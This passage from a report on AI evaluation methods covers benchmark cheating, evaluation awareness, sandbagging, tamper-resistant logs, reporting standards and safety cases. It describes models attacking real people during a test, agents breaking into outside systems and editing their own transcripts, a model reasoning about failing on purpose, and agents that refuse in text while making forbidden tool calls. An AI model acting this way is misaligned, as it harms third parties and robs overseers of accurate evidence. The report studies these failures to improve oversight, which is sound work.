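The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for this measurement, so the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. It instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model couldn't fully automate AI research.

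On a test of dangerous abilities, where a lower score makes the model look safer, METR's usual rule can be the less cautious choice. If an agent broke into the wrong machine to get the answer, recording only that it failed the task understates its hacking ability. The evaluator should apply the rule and also report the attempt separately.

CAISI suggests discarding the affected attempts when cheating is rare and automatically scoring them as failures when it is common. The choice would barely change the average at the rates CAISI found on Cybench. At GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rates, neither rule can replace a rerun with the loophole closed, which at least shows what the agent does without that shortcut.

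CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. Its cybersecurity tests allow agents to install software and visit only approved websites. It recommends adding tests that agents can't see, removing traces of the solution from the environment, and preventing agents from editing the files used in scoring. CAISI also rewrote its instructions after discovering that it had never told agents on Cybench not to look up answers. METR's experience with o3 suggests that such a rule won't stop every agent, but a clear rule helps reviewers decide which attempts broke it. CAISI's clearer rules also reduced false alarms when a model reviewed the transcripts.

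### Recognising a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute found that no harm resulted. The model had wrongly stated that the people it targeted were simulated.

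In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the scenario in a simulation with Mythos 5 and a range of other models. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate. This makes it unlikely that the model attacked only because of an honest mistake about who was real. It may have used the idea of a simulation to justify attacks it was going to make anyway.

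Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays and more often wrote that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

Invented numbers show why the attack rate can't settle this. Suppose two models both attack in 5% of runs when they recognise a test and in 30% when they don't. The older model recognises the test in 20% of runs and the newer one in 70%:

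older model: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%

newer model: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 12.5%

The newer model attacks half as often in the test, but both models would attack 30% of the time in real use, where neither would see signs of a test. An evaluator could find this out by comparing only the runs in which neither model recognised the test, but would need to know which runs those were.

A model may behave better during a test because training has rewarded good behaviour in similar situations, or worse because it treats everyone involved as fictional. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nobody was real, the replays would overstate the danger in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. Their results support that advice, since the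 people involved in July were real and the model's stated belief was a poor guide to what it did.

Recognition is becoming more common in Anthropic's own tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the company's system card (the document published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript from an automated behaviour test, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. These are the shares of transcripts that reached 6:

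| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 43% covers only transcripts in which the investigator found that recognising a test affected Mythos 5.2's choices. The share in which it recognised a test at all could be higher, because recognition with no effect found would score between 2 and 5. The card also gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much, which is cheema's main complaint. Without that estimate, readers don't know how to adjust the other results.

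#### Silence in the transcript

Anthropic looked at internal activity because a model can recognise a test without saying so. In many logs it has little opportunity to do so, and the 28-token replies in the running example hardly leave room for such a remark. The company therefore learns almost nothing from finding no mention of a test in 500 of these replies, particularly as 500 blunt requests for harmful help look very much like a test.

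Reasoning models write much more text, but evaluators don't always receive all of it. UK AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 sets how much it reasons before each step, and it rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that UK AISI classed as cheating.

Training can also stop a model from saying it is being tested without changing how it behaves. METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also reward cheating that the monitor misses. The same could happen if developers penalised remarks about being tested. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was overt and that OpenAI had noticed it. METR might worry more if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

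If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it is unaware of the test. Evaluators get better evidence by changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes, for example by running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may still have recognised the test both times.

### Failing on purpose

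A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, and so should answer wrongly. In another case, o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly. That answer would have scored the same if o3 had never considered underperforming, so the difference was visible only in its reasoning.

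Deliberate failure matters most for claims that a model can't do something. If it could solve a share *p* of the tasks but deliberately fails a share *s* of those, its score is

*p*(1 − *s*)

A model that could solve 60% of the tasks but deliberately fails three quarters of those would score 15%. On 500 tasks the standard error would be 1.6 points, which would not reflect the 45% of tasks it failed on purpose. Repeating the attempts doesn't help much. No successes in 100 attempts would ordinarily put an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate, but that calculation assumes the failures are independent, and a model with a reason to fail one attempt has the same reason to fail the others.

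A model that deliberately underperforms may do so clumsily enough to show in its scores. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives about 25%. A model that scores 10% on 500 questions is more than seven standard errors below that, so it probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. A model that fails easy items but passes harder ones of the same kind is also worth investigating. But if a model deliberately answers at random, its scores will look the same as those of a model that doesn't know the answers. Evaluators can then try to recover the ability, for example by training the model further on a few correct answers. If its score on other items rises by far more than those examples could have taught it, it probably had the ability already.

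A claim that a model can't do something therefore requires evidence that the model was trying.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. Broken tasks can therefore give agents a reason to target the scorer, as well as lowering scores.

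Later that month, according to OpenAI, agents reached the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. METR investigated events only up to 13 July, so its conclusion about motive doesn't cover this second incident.

The agents also tried to alter their own transcripts, wrongly believing that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They succeeded in altering parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, always on a small scale. METR had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, for much of the reading, and its data lacked a small fraction of the activity.

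Evaluators can rely on a log only if it is accurate. If the tested system can change the settings, a reader can't be sure which test it took. If it can read the grading code, a high score may reflect knowledge of the scorer. If it can edit the transcript, a scanner may find no cheating because the agent altered the evidence. The harness should therefore run outside the environment that the agent controls and write each event immediately to storage that the agent can't change. The agent also shouldn't have access to the scoring code or to the credentials for the harness and the storage.

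An agent that controls the machine reporting its actions can put a false report into a secure log. Evaluators therefore need to compare the log with a second record that the agent has no part in producing, such as network traffic logged outside its container or the model provider's own list of requests. Records that reveal later changes help against tampering by people as well as agents, but they can't correct a report that was false when it was logged.

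For the company's 500 requests, this risk is small as long as the model can only return text. If the company repeats the test with an agent that can run commands, a harm rate of 0.000 will also depend on what those commands could access.

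## What outsiders need in order to check a result

The company that ran the test controls the log, even when the tested agent can't alter it. Customers, regulators and other researchers usually see only what the company publishes, which in the running example is a harm rate of 0.000 on 500 requests. What else they need depends on which part of the result they want to check.

### Four kinds of check

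| Check | Question | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score | Does the number follow from the replies? | Every reply and failed attempt; the scorer, including any judge model, its prompt and its verdicts; the reporting rule |
| Rerun the test | Would the same test give a similar result again? | The items; access to the same model version; the code commit; all settings; the provider or backend |
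| Repeat it with other items | Does the result hold beyond these items? | The source of the items and the rules for choosing them; access to the model |
| Confirm the record | Is the record complete and unaltered? | A full list of runs; a copy or fingerprint of the log that the company can't change |

Recomputing a result is usually the easiest check because it needs no new replies from the tested model. If the company saved its judge's verdicts, an outsider can recompute the average exactly. Checking whether the verdicts were right takes longer because someone has to read the replies or score them again.

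A rerun costs more and is harder to interpret. Suppose an outsider sends the same 500 requests and gets 3 harmful replies where the company got none. If both runs had the same harm rate and the replies were independent, each harmful reply was equally likely to occur in either run. The chance that all 3 would occur in the rerun is (1/2)³, or 12.5%, so this is only weak evidence that something differed between the runs. If the outsider got 6 harmful replies and the company still got none, the chance would fall to 1.6%, and the outsider should compare the two set-ups.

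Item records make that comparison much easier. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM tests on three models and compared the new scores with the official ones item by item. On one test, the two sets of records had no items in common, although both runs followed the same instructions for selecting them. A change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the same instructions selected different items. On another test, about 92% of the item scores matched, which is consistent with random variation in the models' replies. Comparing only the average scores would not have distinguished these causes. Evaluators should therefore save the items as well as the instructions for selecting them.

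A test with new items can contradict the company's claim even if the number the company reported is correct. The model may refuse all 500 of the company's requests but help with 2% of an outsider's, perhaps because the outsider's are subtler. To judge whether the two sets are comparable, the outsider needs to know where the company's requests came from and how the company chose them.

None of these three checks would reveal that the company had tested ten checkpoints and published only the best result. An outsider could discover that from a list of every run, but would also need a reason to believe the list was complete.

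### Formats for sharing results

Researchers proposed three formats in 2026 that would give outsiders more to work with.

Batzner and colleagues' Every Eval Ever converts existing evaluation results to a common format. Each run has one file that records who produced the result, whether they also developed the model, how they accessed it, which settings they used and what the score means. An optional second file holds the prompts, replies and scores for individual items. Converters can create these files from the logs of HELM, lm-eval and Inspect, and contributors add results from papers and leaderboards. By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

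The format accepts incomplete records because requiring complete ones would exclude many existing results. Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody can overwrite it. Corrections and retractions are added separately, and conflicting results are all kept, including the two MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines results from that database with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. It shows readers whether settings needed for a rerun are missing, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. Researchers see the missing settings by name, and policymakers can choose a summary in plain language.

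The cards also trace each score to the exact measurement behind it. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 test, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* explains that the cards never fill a gap with an estimate, and that an absent field counts as "a claim not made".

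Rollout cards, which Masters and colleagues proposed after auditing 50 repositories, start from the transcript. A card includes the task, the agent's actions, the results of its tool calls, the files it produced, timings and failures. It also lists every reporting rule the researchers applied. Each rule comes with a "drops manifest", which records the data the rule used and the attempts it excluded or merged. If 20 of the company's 500 replies were empty, the manifest should show whether the harm rate excludes them.

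Every Eval Ever can hold transcripts but doesn't require them, so many of its records support only a comparison of averages. Rollout cards are much better for recomputing a score under another rule or answering a question the original evaluators didn't ask. Masters and colleagues demonstrated this with the published records of GAP, a test of whether agents refuse harmful requests. Of 4,855 replies whose text was safe, 1,002 (20.6%) came with a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those cases the agent refused the request in writing. This finding is less new than Masters and colleagues suggest, because the GAP paper's title already states that safe text doesn't guarantee safe tool calls. But they could compute the figure without running any agents, and it is a serious warning to anyone who measures harm only from an agent's written replies.

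None of the three formats can establish that a company submitted all its runs. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that rollout cards don't prevent selective reporting.

### What published results leave out

Reuel and colleagues used their cards to examine about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped these into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measurement. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one of the settings they considered the minimum for a rerun. The limit on reply length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent tests, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent were always missing.

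For an ordinary test, the minimum is only the temperature and the length limit, so even the 3.5% of combinations that meet it may lack the prompt, the random seed or the name of the backend.

However, these figures cover only what reached the database. A company may have published its temperature setting in an appendix that no contributor copied. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained 0.0%. Developers may well report less, but the zero could also mean that the database captures their announcements poorly.

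Benchmark documentation looks similarly thin. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information that Reuel and colleagues looked for, equivalent to 3 of 28 fields. But they had matching descriptions from their automated source for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the low median partly reflects how few benchmarks that source covers.

Independent confirmation is rare. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. That threshold doesn't account for the size of each test, so some of the 94 disagreements may be due to chance.

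Developers were the only source for just 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks. However, no record of any kind linked to a plan that the evaluators had published before the test, so readers have little protection against selective reporting.

### Official guidance

In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), which is separate from its statistical report, AI 800-3. The draft is voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, and covers choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. It recommends that evaluators document their settings, share details of the evaluation, consider publishing results for each item along with averages, and qualify their claims. It classes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.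 The comment period closed on 31 March, and guidance from other governments still cited the draft in July.

Two groups of critics wanted NIST to add different things. Princeton University researchers asked for measures of reliability, which cover whether an agent succeeds consistently, copes with reworded requests and faulty tools, recognises when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe mistakes. Their study of 14 models found that accuracy rose steadily from early 2024 to late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. They recommend several runs of each task as a basic requirement, and call transcripts "a prerequisite for meaningful safety and compliance evaluation". Transcripts would help outsiders check results the most, because outsiders can calculate many of the other measures from transcripts of repeated runs.

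Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), signed NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The letter focuses on what evaluators measure. It asks for tests of discrimination in areas such as housing, lending and employment, benchmarks designed for those areas, and monitoring after release. It also asks for a plan to replace any judge model that its provider retires. When NFHA tested how language models recommend homes to buyers, people who read the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

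The international network's guidance, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced on 23 July, is more specific about records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep:

- full logs of the tested model, including its inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment
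- separate logs of the judge model
- the model version, the provider, the code commit and all settings
- labels that distinguish debugging, development and final runs
- a record of each change to the prompts or settings, with the reason and the effect
- whether the model's safeguards were on or off

These records would give an outsider most of what they need to recompute a result and rerun the test. The labels also help an outsider check that the results are complete, since they show which ones came from rehearsals. But the guidance is mostly about keeping records, which an evaluator can do without showing them to anyone. It also excludes tests of safeguards and refusals, so the company with 500 harmful requests couldn't cite it as a standard for that test, although the advice on records would still be useful.

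The European Union comes closest to making such practices compulsory. Its AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The Code of Practice for those models is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the network, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A 0.000 reported on its own would not meet these requirements. However, signatories report in detail to the EU's AI Office, so a company could satisfy the regulator without giving the public a way to rerun the test.

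NIST has since begun work on a different kind of evaluation, the uplift study. On 24 November, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it invited comments on another draft until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with what they could do without it, for example with an internet search. This measure is closer to the harm most people worry about than a count of refusals is.

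### Signed logs and trusted hardware

Good records are of limited use to a sceptic if the company could have changed them, but cryptography can make changes detectable. A hash function computes a short fingerprint from a file. Changing even one character gives a different fingerprint, and if the hash function is sound, constructing another file with the same fingerprint is impractical.

To protect a history of runs, the company can include each fingerprint in the calculation of the next:

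*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the record of run *i*, H is the hash function and *h*ᵢ is the new fingerprint. If someone later edits or deletes run 7, the stored fingerprints from that point no longer match. The company could recalculate them all to hide the change, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of the latest one. A regulator could keep it without learning anything useful about the requests or replies. If the company also signs the fingerprint with a private key, it can't easily deny later that the record is its own.

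This protects only the runs that the company entered, so the company could test ten checkpoints and enter one. That is harder to excuse if the company has deposited a plan in advance that names the model, the settings and the number of runs, and includes a fingerprint of the 500 requests. The international network describes this practice, called preregistration, as best practice. A company could still do trial runs in secret, but it would then be breaking its own published plan.

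Trusted hardware can provide evidence that a particular program produced a result. A trusted execution environment is a protected area inside a computer, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens there. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Outsiders can then compare it with the fingerprint of the published evaluation code.

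*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to run safety benchmarks in which the developer supplies the model, the auditor supplies the test items, and neither has to reveal them to the other, even during the test. Users could later verify that they were using the model that passed. The researchers built a prototype and ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights are public.

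Such a system could prove that a given model scored 0.000 on a given set of requests with a given scorer. If the scorer counts empty replies as harmless, the hardware will still sign the misleading result. The system can't show that the requests were realistic, that the model was unaware of the test, or that the company didn't discard earlier certificates. Outsiders also have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way into the protected area. For an agent that acts on outside systems, the certificate covers only what happened inside the environment.

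### Reasons to withhold, and controlled access

Publishing every log would make checking easier, but evaluators have good reasons not to. Canada's innovation department (ISED) gives several in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by members of the international network.

Publishing test items creates a risk of contamination, because developers can train on them directly or use them to generate similar training items. According to ISED, evaluators would therefore have to withhold a large share of a test to reduce the risk substantially, though the right amount is still under debate.

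Another reason to withhold records is that publishing them can be dangerous. Test sets on biological weapons or cyberattacks can contain detailed correct answers, and a complete record of successful attacks on a model's safeguards shows readers how to repeat them. In the running example, publishing 500 refusals is harmless, but publishing the five helpful replies that a worse model gave might not be.

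Transcripts can also contain personal information, for instance from real conversations or from files that an agent opened. Companies want to protect trade secrets too, such as their system instructions or details of an unreleased model.

These are strong reasons to withhold some prompts and replies, but they hardly explain the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found. Publishing a temperature setting, a length limit or a count of failed calls wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and would reveal little about how a company trained its model.

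ISED recommends different levels of access to sensitive material. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes could see more under suitable controls, and developers could get the details they need to fix a weakness. Evaluators who keep a dataset secret should still explain how they made and validated it, perhaps with a few artificial examples. Rollout cards record what the publisher removed and why, and whether the release is complete, redacted, restricted or only a description.

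The company could publish its settings, its reporting rule, its judge's measured error rate, and the numbers of harmful, harmless and missing replies. It could give a government institute all 500 requests and replies, the raw logs and the list of runs. The institute could then recompute the score, rerun the test and try its own requests.

The public would have to trust the institute, which is easier if the institute has no financial interest in the result. For this reason, ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. Controlled access is much less useful if the company picks the reviewer, decides which runs the reviewer may see, and can block an unfavourable report.

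The outside audits that companies have agreed to with the White House could face these problems. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

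The deadlines alone don't determine whether the auditors will see test logs, rerun any tests or publish their findings. If the auditors mainly examine internal controls, they could check whether a company records every run and prevents staff from editing the results, which is especially hard for outsiders to establish. But they could approve those controls without reading any of the 500 replies.

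## From a test result to a safety claim

An auditor who reads all 500 replies and confirms the harm rate of 0.000 still has to decide what that number means for the model's release. Developers increasingly set out this reasoning in a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. In the running example, the log of 500 refusals is the evidence, "the model is safe to release" is the claim, and the argument has to explain why the evidence supports the claim.

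Engineers developed safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. They build these systems to precise specifications and can list their likely faults. Developers of language models find out much of what a model can do only after training it, so their safety arguments depend heavily on tests.

### Six claims and their premises

Developers use automated results to support at least six kinds of claim. Each needs premises that the result itself can't supply:

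| Claim | Further premises | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do X | The test represents X; the testers brought out the model's best performance; the model was trying | Weak elicitation |
| It stays below a threshold | The threshold refers to something the test measures; the gap is larger than the likely error | Nobody has said which result would cross the threshold |
| It does X at most at rate *r* | The test items represent real use; the trials are independent; the scorer catches X | Real requests differ from the test requests |
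| Its safeguards hold | The testers were as skilled and persistent as real attackers; the released product has the same safeguards | Someone finds an attack that the testers didn't try |
| It is safer than another model | Both models took the same test under suitable settings; the gap is larger than chance would explain | The ranking reverses under other settings |
| It is no worse than the last version | The last version was acceptable; the test can detect a small increase in risk | Small increases add up |

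The last column is a judgement based on the failures in earlier sections, not a count of failed safety cases.

Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how the testers tried to draw out harmful replies, how they sampled and scored them, and which threat they had in mind. People can easily misread the rate as a fact about the model alone. Kaur compares safety tests with the indirect measures in drug trials. For example, lower blood pressure is good evidence that a drug prevents strokes only if it predicts fewer strokes in the patients who will take the drug. Likewise, a low harm rate is good evidence of safety only if it predicts less harm in use.

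A claim that a model is below a risk threshold needs a threshold that some possible result would cross. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it judged the model to be below CB-2, the second of its thresholds for biological risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence, which came from people working with the model rather than from an automated test. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

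The time estimates suggest a large and growing benefit to users, but the feasibility scores suggest that the resulting plans wouldn't work. Anthropic had to decide which measure to give more weight. Mowshowitz agrees with its decision but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

A claim that compares two models depends on how well the other model was assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reported that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic had already rated Fable 5's alignment risk, the risk that a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend, as very low. The comparison is reassuring if that rating was right and Opus 5 isn't more capable in a particular dangerous area. Lee and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the baseline in a "no worse than baseline"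 argument often hasn't been formally certified.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can also let safety decline slowly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated its alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. If a company accepts any update that raises the harm rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points, five passing updates could take the rate from 0.4% to 1.9%. The company might not notice the individual increases, because detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.7% four times in five would take about 9,500 independent requests per version. Comparing every version with a fixed baseline would make the total increase much easier to see.

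### How hard the testers tried

A low score supports an inability claim only if the testers would probably have found the ability had it been there. Let *e* be the chance that their elicitation brings out the ability in a model that has it. If a model without the ability always fails, the likelihood ratio for a failure is

P(failure | has the ability) / P(failure | lacks the ability) = 1 − *e*

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability. If the model then fails the test, that probability drops to 44% when *e* = 0.2 and to about 5% when *e* = 0.95, although the published score would be the same in both cases.

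Evaluators rarely know *e*, but they can raise it by improving the agent's tools and prompts, allowing more attempts, or training a copy of the model not to refuse. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that tool-use errors can account for more than half of an agent's failed tasks. In Lewis's experiment, a better scaffold raised successes from 43 to 72 of 169 tasks.

Spending more can also raise a score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the performance of cybersecurity agents rose log-linearly with the number of tokens they used, across orders of magnitude. In a log-linear relationship, each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of points:

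score = *a* + *b* log₁₀(tokens)

If each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 percentage points, an agent that scores 10% with 1 million tokens would score 20% with 10 million and 30% with 100 million. As long as the score is still rising, a result at one token budget can't show that the model is unable to do better. The evaluator should state the budget and, for a claim about misuse, choose one at least as large as an attacker could afford.

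Kirgis and colleagues note that whether a token limit is a flaw depends on what the test is supposed to measure. A company whose product always stops after 1 million tokens should test it with that limit, but the limit would be wrong for a government that wants to know what criminals could do with the model's weights.

A larger budget doesn't help if the model is failing on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it therefore collected evidence besides the scores, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. A developer can answer questions that outside testers can't, but the inability claim then depends partly on trusting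 the developer.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is in.
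- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the second premise with tests on tasks that serve as proxies for the abilities a scheming model would need.

Six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months examining the case, with little involvement from DeepMind. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, asked three questions about the test evidence:

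1. Do the tests reasonably represent the ability?
2. Do the results robustly show that the model did badly on them?
3. How far do the results carry over to use?

They reached the same verdicts for both abilities:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not reliably show the ability on these tests | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| The model lacks the ability at the level that matters in use | Weak support | Weak support |

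The reviewers used verbal ratings and declined to publish point estimates of the strength of the evidence. To calculate a likelihood ratio, they would have had to estimate how probable each result was if the model had the ability and if it didn't, and they considered such estimates highly subjective. The pieces of evidence also overlapped. The main disputes were about what the tests measured and whether the results would carry over to actual use, which more precise arithmetic wouldn't settle.

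An invented example shows how much overlap can matter. Suppose a model with the ability has a 50% chance of failing each of ten tests, while a model without it always fails. If the tests are independent, ten failures have a likelihood ratio of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, which is very strong evidence of inability. Now add a 20% chance that a shared problem, such as a missing tool or deliberate underperformance, makes a capable model fail every test. The ratio becomes

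0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.201

More tests with the same problem could never bring it below 0.2. Kaur similarly argues that if a model recognises a test and adopts a single strategy for the whole evaluation, that strategy limits how much can be learned from all the results together.

Barrett and colleagues also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. The reviewers' best counterexample is a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024. The update passed through the company's ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything. It crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone.

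Their other example is weaker. A software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, but the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm is $1 billion.

The CrowdStrike failure is good evidence that access to important systems can matter more than stealth. But it was an accident, so it doesn't show how often a deliberate attempt would get past the same controls. It also doesn't affect the claim that a scheming model would need situational awareness. DeepMind could drop the stealth requirement and still argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks situational awareness, but the case would then depend entirely on evidence that the reviewers considered weak for real use.

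The reviewers applied a demanding standard. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, and they judged whether the case could support a release decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. They also objected that DeepMind hadn't proved that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose, but perhaps no current test could prove this.

Some of their other criticisms would be easier to address. DeepMind didn't define severe harm, specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or say how long the case would remain valid. A safety case like this one needs an expiry date because it relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve. Developers want more situational awareness, for example, because it makes a model more useful.

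### Safe text with forbidden actions

The truth of a safety claim can depend on whether "the model" includes its tools. In the GAP data that Masters and colleagues re-analysed, 1,002 of the 4,855 replies with safe text came with a forbidden tool call. None of the 1,002 revealed forbidden content in the text, so they wouldn't have been caught by a better text scorer, a person reading every word of the replies, or a larger sample of text.

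If an agent refused all 500 requests in the running example and the same proportion applied, about 103 of its refusals would come with a forbidden call. A text scorer would still give a harm rate of 0.000. The upper bound of about 0.6% would still hold for harmful text, but not for harmful actions.

The GAP figure applies to the models and tools tested, and another model with different tools could do much better or worse. A forbidden call may also do no damage if the tool rejects it. A chatbot without tools can't make such calls, so evidence from its text may be enough. A company that sells an agent should either limit its claim to what the agent writes or also score the agent's tool calls and their effects.

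### From 43% to "low" risk

One automated result in the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is the 43% of transcripts in which recognising a test affected Mythos 5.2's choices. Using the scoring rules that cheema quotes and the overall rating that Mowshowitz discusses, readers can trace the path from the transcripts to a conclusion about risk:

| Step | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|
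| Define what counts as evaluation awareness | People at Anthropic chose the definition |
| Examine the model's internal activity in each transcript | People chose the tools and the instructions |
| Have a judge score the evidence from 1 to 10 | People wrote the scale |
| Calculate the share of scores that are 6 or higher | People chose the cut-off; the rest is arithmetic |
| Rate the model's overall misalignment risk as low | People weighed this result against all the other evidence |

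Changing the cut-off would change the 43%, but the last step requires the most judgement. Suppose the test had found harmful behaviour in 1% of all transcripts, all of them among the 57% where awareness had no detected effect. If the model would have misbehaved as often in the other 43% had it not recognised a test, its overall rate would be 1%/0.57, or about 1.8%. If it behaved well in those transcripts only because it recognised a test, the rate could be as high as 44%.

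According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but the card hardly helps readers choose between such different possibilities.

Mowshowitz says these risk assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", but he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low.

### When models pass the tests

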